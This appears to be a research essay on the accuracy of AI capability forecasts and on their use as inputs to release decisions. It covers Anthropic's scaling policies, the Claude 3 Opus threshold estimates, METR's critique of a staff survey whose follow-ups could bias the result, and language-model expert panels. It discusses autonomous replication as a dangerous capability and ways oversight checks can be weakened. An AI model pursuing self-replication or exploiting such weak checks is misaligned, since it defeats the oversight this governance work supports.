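Many of AI Digest's respondents wrongly suspected that companies would hide alarming results, but this can explain only a small part of why forecasts missed. Epoch AI notes that the same suspicion would apply to every category of risk, yet respondents thought a rise in the biology category only about half as likely as one in cybersecurity or autonomy. They rated biology lower mainly because they doubted models would give beginners meaningful help. The suspicion can't explain the misses in the virology survey, because outside researchers ran that test.

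The forecast may also have been less wrong than it looks, because outsiders know only about the results that companies publish. OpenAI, for example, stopped rating its models on persuasion, so outsiders can't say what level they would have reached.

### Borrowing from slower fields

Superforecasters earned their reputation on geopolitical questions, where things usually stay as they are. Expecting no change also worked well in the 2022 tournament, where a formula that assumed it did at least as well as individual forecasters. This habit fails for AI, though forecasters would naturally carry it over.

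The evidence for this is circumstantial. None of the written reasons that Epoch AI describes compare AI with a slower field. The same superforecasters also expected far too much of hydrogen and carbon capture, so they were not simply assuming that technology changes slowly.

Forecasters also departed from the historical record when they had it in front of them. Halstead and Righetti gave their respondents a draft of their report on worms, and calculate that major worms did about $1 billion of damage a year between 2009 and 2025. Asked for the total damage expected in 2026 with no further improvement in AI, the median superforecaster said about $10 billion and the median expert about $15 billion, figures that Halstead and Righetti find implausible. But when the superforecasters were asked only for the probability of a $10 billion worm, their answers implied about $1 billion a year. Changing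 the form of the question therefore changed the same people's estimates by a factor of ten, more than most of the proposed causes of missed forecasts could.

In the laboratory trial, borrowing from another field would have helped, because forecasters usually overestimate effects in social science experiments too.

Of the six explanations, outdated knowledge is the best supported. Assuming the wrong rate of progress comes next, whether people did so by averaging two trends or by ignoring trends. Straight-line thinking and overrated tests probably made the errors worse. Corporate silence and slow reference classes may have affected some forecasters, but there is little evidence that they did.

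### Whether the bias is real

A simple count can make the evidence for a bias look stronger than it is. Of ten clear misses on tests, nine were too low or too late. The ten are the four results in the 2022 tournament, the VCT, three of AI Digest's benchmarks (Cybench, OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified), and the expert panel's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro and FrontierMath. If the misses were independent and equally likely to go either way, at least nine would fall on the same side only about 2% of the time.

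The ten misses are not independent, because a few general models produced most of these results. If the misses reflect only three separate surprises, all three would go in the same direction by chance one time in four.

The thresholds people check are also a biased sample, because nobody has announced a date for a threshold that AI failed to reach. If a perfectly calibrated virology respondent gave each of the thirteen scenarios a 3% chance of arriving within three months, and the scenarios were independent, at least one would still arrive that early about a third of the time. The VCT result therefore looks like much weaker evidence of poor forecasting, though it is still some evidence, because AI has probably reached a second threshold too.

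The choice of forecasts can even determine whether predictions look too early or too late. AI Forecast Ledger's anonymous website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. Four of the five it had settled by September missed because the predicted events did not happen in time, including predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The only correct prediction was of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

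The record of bold forecasts is skewed in the opposite direction from that of cautious ones, which can be proved wrong before their date only if the event comes early. Bold predictions for 2025 have already come due, and they were always more likely to overestimate progress than to underestimate it.

No published scoring of AI forecasts seems to correct for all of this. The closest substitute is a set of questions with fixed deadlines, where the organisers score every question that comes due, whatever the answer. Three of the studies roughly fit this description. In the Metaculus tournament of 2019 to 2023 and the 2022 tournament, forecasts were too low on AI benchmarks but too high on other things, such as computing power and climate technology. In AI Digest's survey, the median forecast was only about 6.5 percentage points too low on average across the four benchmarks scored in percentages.

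There is fair evidence that people underestimate AI benchmark scores, since the pattern appears in all three sets, though weakly in the last. There is no good evidence that people underestimate AI in general. AI Digest's respondents were unusually enthusiastic about AI, so their small error may be due more to who they were than to one-year forecasts being easy. The expert panel's one-year forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro was far too low.

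### Whether better information or training helps

Seeing earlier forecasts fall short hasn't been enough to stop forecasters from underestimating AI progress. Grey and Segerie report that forecasters in Steinhardt's contests still guessed too low after models had surprised them in earlier rounds. The expert panel had also seen GPT-5.2 overtake its programming forecast, but a few months later it gave a median time-horizon forecast that a model nearly reached before the survey closed.

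The clearest evidence that information improves forecasts comes from AI Digest's survey. OpenAI announced o3's FrontierMath score partway through, and the median error on that question was two-thirds smaller among people who answered after the announcement than among those who answered before, and in the opposite direction. But people chose when to answer, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

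*AI-augmented predictions* tested whether people forecast better with the help of a language model. One group's assistant gave advice in the style of a superforecaster, and another's gave what the researchers call noisy advice. A control group used a weaker model that gave no forecasting advice. Leaving out one question with extreme answers, the first assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the noisy one by 29%. The noisy assistant's gain was about 70% as large, so most of the benefit probably came from the model's knowledge or from having something to argue with. The researchers warn that the excluded question had a large effect and that the result needs more testing. The questions were not about AI thresholds.

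AI systems can now make the forecasts themselves. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the best systems' scores were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. It also puts general-purpose models only about six months behind the specialised forecasting systems. Since outdated knowledge is the best-supported cause of error, a forecaster that can answer the same question again after every new model release would be valuable even if it were no more accurate than a person.

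Alexander's main worry is how far this success will carry over to less ordinary questions. He lists conditional forecasts first, and these include nearly all the estimates of harm in these studies. Dates for capability thresholds are also hard to predict, because an AI forecaster has as few past examples to learn from as a human does. Testing it on thresholds that models have already reached would be difficult too, since a current model's training data may describe them. Researchers would need a model whose training data ended before the event, or they would have to write new questions and wait for the outcomes.

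## Using human forecasts to decide on training and release

A company can use a forecast as a reason to prepare safeguards for a dangerous capability, or as a reason to believe it doesn't need them yet. An error is much worse in the second case, because it leaves the company unprepared. The distinction matters most when a company or government makes its decision to train or release a model depend on the forecast, which is then called a gating input. Gating inputs are usually test results, but some tests have become too easy to show whether a model has a dangerous capability, and human judgment has begun to replace them.

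### Where companies have to forecast

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains the clearest duty to forecast. Companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Signatories sort the risks from their models into tiers, and Measure 1.1 requires them to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. Measure 3.1 also lists forecasts of general trends, such as growth in computing power, among the background information companies can gather when they assess a risk.

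Neither measure makes a release depend on the forecast or requires a company to score its earlier estimates against what happened. Scoring them would take little work and would show whether people who can see unreleased models forecast thresholds better than outside panels.

The European Commission's taskforce of signatories has discussed combining different companies' estimates into an industry view, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. Pooling forecasts usually makes them more accurate, but the taskforce would learn more by asking when the first company will reach a tier, because that date matters more to a regulator than the date for a typical company. Suppose five companies each see a 10% chance of reaching a tier within a year. The chance that at least one of them does is 41% if their chances are independent, and 10%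 if they all depend on the same advance.

Anthropic has required less forecasting over time. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under its original 2023 policy, the company committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Its tests also had to leave a fixed margin below the danger point, equivalent to a sixfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the fixed margin with its staff's informal estimates of how much further work would improve a model's results.

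Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept that requirement. After each full round of tests, staff had to forecast how likely the results were to improve before the next round. Anthropic said it aimed to improve these forecasts until it could rely on them to judge risk, which implies that it could not yet do so. But the policy's main test also required a forecast, including a judgment about which advances to expect. To keep a model under its existing safeguards, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold unless there were "surprising advances" in widely available methods of improving it after training.

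Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, does not require the company to forecast when a model will reach a threshold. Instead, Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. Frequent measurement can reasonably replace some forecasting, because a forecast then only has to cover the few months until the next report.

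Expectations still matter in the threshold for automated AI research in Anthropic's policy. One way to cross it is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the previous rate, with automation as a plausible cause. This could soon require a difficult judgment, because METR's estimate of the recent speed-up at Anthropic is already close to double. METR's estimate uses a different baseline from the policy, which compares current progress with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much to the research. The policy also does not state how confident Anthropic must be that the rate has doubled.

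The policy also makes one decision depend on a forecast about competitors. If Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a model that crosses this threshold, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will do so soon, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If Anthropic is uncertain about its rivals, it has no duty to delay. Panels of forecasters disagree widely even about public test scores, so clear evidence about a rival's unreleased models will probably be rare. Anthropic says it may pause in other circumstances but has not committed to do so.

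### The Claude 3 Opus estimates

Anthropic published explicit probabilities in 2024, when it evaluated Claude 3 Opus. The company had defined "red lines", capabilities too dangerous for its existing precautions, and "yellow lines", tests that a model would pass before it reached a red line. If a model passed a yellow line, Anthropic had to pause training and deployment until it had stronger safeguards or a better test showing that the model was below the red line.

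Claude 3 Opus had not passed any yellow line. Anthropic's staff then estimated the chance that it would do so after three more months of work on getting better results from the same model, without further pretraining. They put the chance at 30% for the line on autonomous replication (copying itself and surviving without human help), 30% for at least one line on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and 5% for a line on hacking. The chance that it would pass at least one line was therefore between 30% and 65%, depending on how much the three events overlapped.

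A reader of *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post Anthropic published at about the same time, asked online how high such a probability would have to be before the company treated the line as crossed. An Anthropic employee who had contributed to the estimates replied that he would keep going at basically any probability. He argued that the yellow lines already had a built-in safety margin and that pausing early would disrupt work that could go into safeguards or better tests. He said the estimates were useful for deciding which tests to improve, but tying a pause to them would risk "some pretty nasty epistemic distortions".

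He is right about the distortions. If an estimate of 30% would halt a project and 5% would not, the people making the estimate would have a strong reason to say 5%. His argument about the margin works for a model that stays on Anthropic's servers, because the company was retesting its best model every three months. It works less well for a stolen model. The reader pointed out that the policy called for Anthropic to use its best techniques in testing because a thief might find ways to get more out of the model.

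Nobody seems to have scored the estimates, and doing so would be hard. The employee said his numbers allowed for uncertainty about which yellow lines Anthropic would set for the next round, but the reader had assumed they referred to the existing lines. Anthropic said in *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* that it might explore forecasting as a source of evidence about risk, as other industries do. To do that well, it would first have to set the rule for resolving forecasts.

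### Ruling out a threshold by asking staff

In February 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed one of its thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model acknowledges that it had roughly reached the benchmark scores previously used to rule this out. The company therefore relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees, and reported that none of them believed the model could do the job, even with the improvements they expected in the near future. Anthropic had also surveyed its staff about the previous model, Opus 4.5.

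METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found serious problems with the survey. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as less than a 50% chance. Sixteen people who each thought the chance was 40% would all have chosen it, and Anthropic could have reported a unanimous "no".

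Five of the 16 initially chose something other than "Unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR learned that one of the five never directly gave a new answer. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed these people hard, but it noted that following up only on worrying answers could bias the result. The survey's title and introduction also made clear that it was meant to help decide whether the stricter level applied.

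Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who did not expect the model to be dangerous but thought the process was "flimsy". He pointed to the potential for groupthink and social pressure among colleagues. METR also doubted, based on its earlier experiments, that people accurately judge how AI affects their own work.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but mostly because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated research in any risky field. Companies cannot use evidence from public use to decide whether to release a model, because that evidence only exists after the release.

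Anthropic didn't rely on the survey alone. It had promised to write a sabotage risk report for any frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, to the standard the threshold would require, so that compliance would not depend on "difficult and subjective assessments". Treating a threshold as crossed when nobody can confidently rule it out is much safer than asking 16 colleagues for a clearer answer.

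Anthropic has since raised the threshold. A model now meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company sees or expects the doubling in the rate of progress. In July 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing those staff, which is a much higher threshold than the one in the survey.

### What a forecast should be allowed to decide

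People who agree on how accurate forecasts have been can still disagree about how to use them. One view is that capabilities have arrived earlier than forecast too often for forecasts to justify permitting anything. A company that delays safeguards because experts expect a threshold to be reached in 2031 won't have them in place if a model reaches it in 2027. METR made a similar criticism of the staff survey, arguing that the answers could not show that a dangerous capability was very unlikely.

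This position is too strict if it means that permission can never rest on a forecast, because every release involves some guess about what users or thieves will later get the model to do. A more persuasive rule is that a forecast should never replace a test that someone could run. The case for this rule doesn't depend on forecasters being biased, because a company that waits until the median forecast date will be late half the time even if that median is accurate.

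People who want forecasts to serve as early warnings demand less of them. The Anthropic employee thought high estimates were useful because they showed where to invest in harder tests. Anthropic wrote in *Reflections* that it wanted to gather evidence and prepare safeguards before a model became dangerous, and that this required extrapolating from current evidence. Forecasters have usually expected AI to reach given test scores later than it did, so if they say a threshold is close, that is a good reason to prepare. But the same forecasters overestimated how well novices with AI would do in the laboratory, so their warnings about practical help deserve more scepticism.

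Others object that a model that passes a test early is not necessarily dangerous early. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (2025), Ho and Berg of Epoch AI asked whether companies' biology tests measure what they are meant to. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues call capability tests an imperfect proxy for risk and add that a company that measures only capability can't tell how much its safeguards reduce the risk.

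Acting early also has drawbacks. Filters that block dangerous biology questions can block legitimate researchers too. Pausing has far greater drawbacks, and Anthropic argues in its 2026 policy that a pause by one careful developer could let the least careful ones set the pace. These objections are much stronger against pausing than against adding safeguards as a precaution, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4. They are also weaker for hacking than for biology, because a model can do most of a hacker's work itself.

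Conditional forecasts of risk may stay useful even when the predicted dates are wrong. Sarma and colleagues recommend them to decision-makers, and Murray and colleagues tie their estimates of harm to test scores instead of years. If a model reaches a score four years early, the estimate for that score is already available. But these estimates are hard to check, and, as in the virology survey, forecasters may have pictured a more capable system than the one that reaches the score. Conditional forecasts are therefore better for deciding which thresholds need the strongest safeguards than for calculating an exact level of acceptable risk.

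### An invented trigger rule

In a made-up example, a panel at the end of 2026 estimates a 10% chance that a model will reach a capability threshold within a year, and gives a median date of the end of 2030. For these forecasts to be consistent, the chance of reaching the threshold in each year from 2028 to 2030, if no model has reached it before then, must average about 18%.

| By the end of | Chance that a model has reached the threshold |
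|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% |
| 2028 | 26% |
| 2029 | 39% |
| 2030 | 50% |

Two companies can use the same forecast and be differently prepared. Suppose one plans to put safeguards in place at the panel's median date for a model reaching a capability threshold, and the other plans to do so once the forecast chance of that happening within a year is at least 10%. If a model reaches the threshold in 2027, before the median date, the first company will have done nothing, while the second will have started preparing. The forecast was not necessarily wrong, since it gave some chance of this happening that early.

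The drawback of the second company's approach is false alarms. If it faces ten thresholds with the same forecast, and the forecasts are accurate, it will prepare for all ten, but models will reach only about one of them in 2027. Even for a single threshold, its safeguards would run for an average of about 2.7 of the four years to the end of 2030 before they were needed. After several alarms with no visible danger, managers may start to ignore them.

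Whether this is worthwhile depends on what safeguards cost and what they prevent. Suppose they cost C a year, an unprotected crossing would cause expected harm of L, and the safeguards would prevent a share e of it. If the chance of a crossing that year is p, the company should act when

p × e × L > C

If the safeguards cost $30 million and would halve the expected harm from a $1 billion disaster, the company should act at any probability above 6%, so 10% is high enough. If they cost $100 million, it should wait for 20%. A 10% trigger is therefore sensible for cheap filters but perhaps not for a long pause. This calculation counts the harm to everyone, but the company would pay for the safeguards and bear only part of the harm, which is a reason not to let it choose the trigger alone.

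The forecast should also cover the time it takes to build the safeguards. If a company can switch on a filter in a month, it can rely on frequent tests. Forecasts are more valuable for decisions about security against theft, which takes longer to build. Anthropic wrote in *Reflections* that its next security standard would require changes to every aspect of employees' daily work, when about 8% of its staff already worked in areas related to security.

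A 10% trigger would have had mixed success on real forecasts. Assuming a steady chance over time, a virology survey respondent whose median date was the end of 2030 gave AI about an 11% chance of matching the best team within a year, just enough to prompt action. A respondent whose median was the end of 2035 gave it 6%, which was too low. In the exploit survey, the median expert's and superforecaster's dates imply chances of about 10% and 14%, so both would have prompted action. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave more than a 10% chance to only one of the four AI results that later happened, while the experts did so for three.

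One way to catch more capabilities that arrive early would be to act when a quarter of the panel, rather than half, sees at least a 10% chance. Panelists disagree enough for this to make a difference. It would also cause more false alarms, and on a small panel a few forecasters with extreme views could trigger action.

### Risk models and simulated experts

Much of the work on improving these forecasts adapts the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately, see a summary of everyone's reasons and then revise. Murray and colleagues used it to estimate how AI changes the harm from cyberattacks. They built nine models of attacks, such as ransomware, each with four parts: the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage if it does. Nine security experts estimated how these parts would change as AI solved harder problems on two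 hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench.

The experts did this for only one of the nine models. For the other eight, the researchers had language models play the role of experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible numbers. In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimates implied that the AI available at the time increased total risk. The human experts disagreed more as the tasks got harder, and much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities.

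The simulated experts gave probabilities close to the humans' but often gave lower figures for quantities, so their estimates of total risk were lower. They were also less uncertain, especially about more capable AI. Nobody knows which group was more accurate, but a company that used the simulated experts to decide that a release was safe would be relying on lower risk estimates with narrower ranges, especially for the more capable AI that the humans were least sure about. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

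Tying risk to test scores also fails once models solve the whole test, because the scores can't distinguish a model slightly better than the test requires from one far better. Researchers would then have to add harder tests and ask the experts again. Models could already solve most of Cybench by the end of 2025.

Repeating a forecast with a human panel is slow. A Delphi study with three rounds usually takes three to four months, according to Lorenz and Fritz (2026) in *Scalable Delphi*. Human panels can't keep up with new AI models at that pace, and outdated knowledge of current models was the best-supported cause of past errors. Lorenz and Fritz tested whether a panel of language models could do the work instead. Each model received the description of a different kind of expert, made an estimate, read a summary of the panel's arguments and revised its estimate.

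Nobody can observe the true risk of an attack, so Lorenz and Fritz tested the panels on quantities they could verify. They hid one AI system's score on a hacking benchmark and asked a panel to estimate it from the other scores. Across three benchmarks, estimates from the two leading models they used correlated with the real scores at 0.91 to 0.98 and were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Guessing the average of the other scores was off by 12 to 20 points. The panels lost most of their accuracy when the researchers hid the names of the systems and benchmarks, so their estimates relied on prior knowledge of the systems, not just on patterns in the numbers.

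The panels were much worse at judging their own uncertainty. Their ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. This matters for trigger rules, which depend on less likely outcomes such as a capability arriving early. Even if a panel's central estimate is good, a range that is too narrow puts too little probability on early arrival, so a rule set to trigger at 10% probability can fail to trigger when it should.

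Lorenz and Fritz also used simulated panels to repeat three studies that had used human experts, two on hacking and one on rising sea levels. The simulated panels agreed with the human ones on most quantities. They differed most on long-term forecasts and open-ended counts, where every panel was least certain. In one case the researchers traced a persistent gap to an ambiguous question, and the estimates became consistent after they reworded it and ran the panel again. This is harder to do with a human panel, which has usually disbanded by the time anyone finds the ambiguity. But agreement with human experts is weak evidence of accuracy when the outcomes are unknown. Fritz also worked on Murray and colleagues' report, so the two projects are not entirely independent.

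Developers could also use AI systems that forecast events directly, although it is disputed whether these systems have matched superforecasters. Even matching them would not make the systems reliable enough to determine whether training or release goes ahead, because superforecasters gave low probabilities to several AI results that soon happened. If an AI company asked its own model about that model's successor, outsiders would also need to check the answer.

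For now, the most useful approach is probably to have AI panels update their estimates after each major release and have people investigate whenever an estimate moves sharply. People would also have to judge any new model that is stronger than those the panel has seen, which is always the case when a company is deciding whether to release its most capable model yet. On one of Lorenz and Fritz's benchmarks, the simulated experts made their largest errors when the hidden system was better than all the systems they had been shown.
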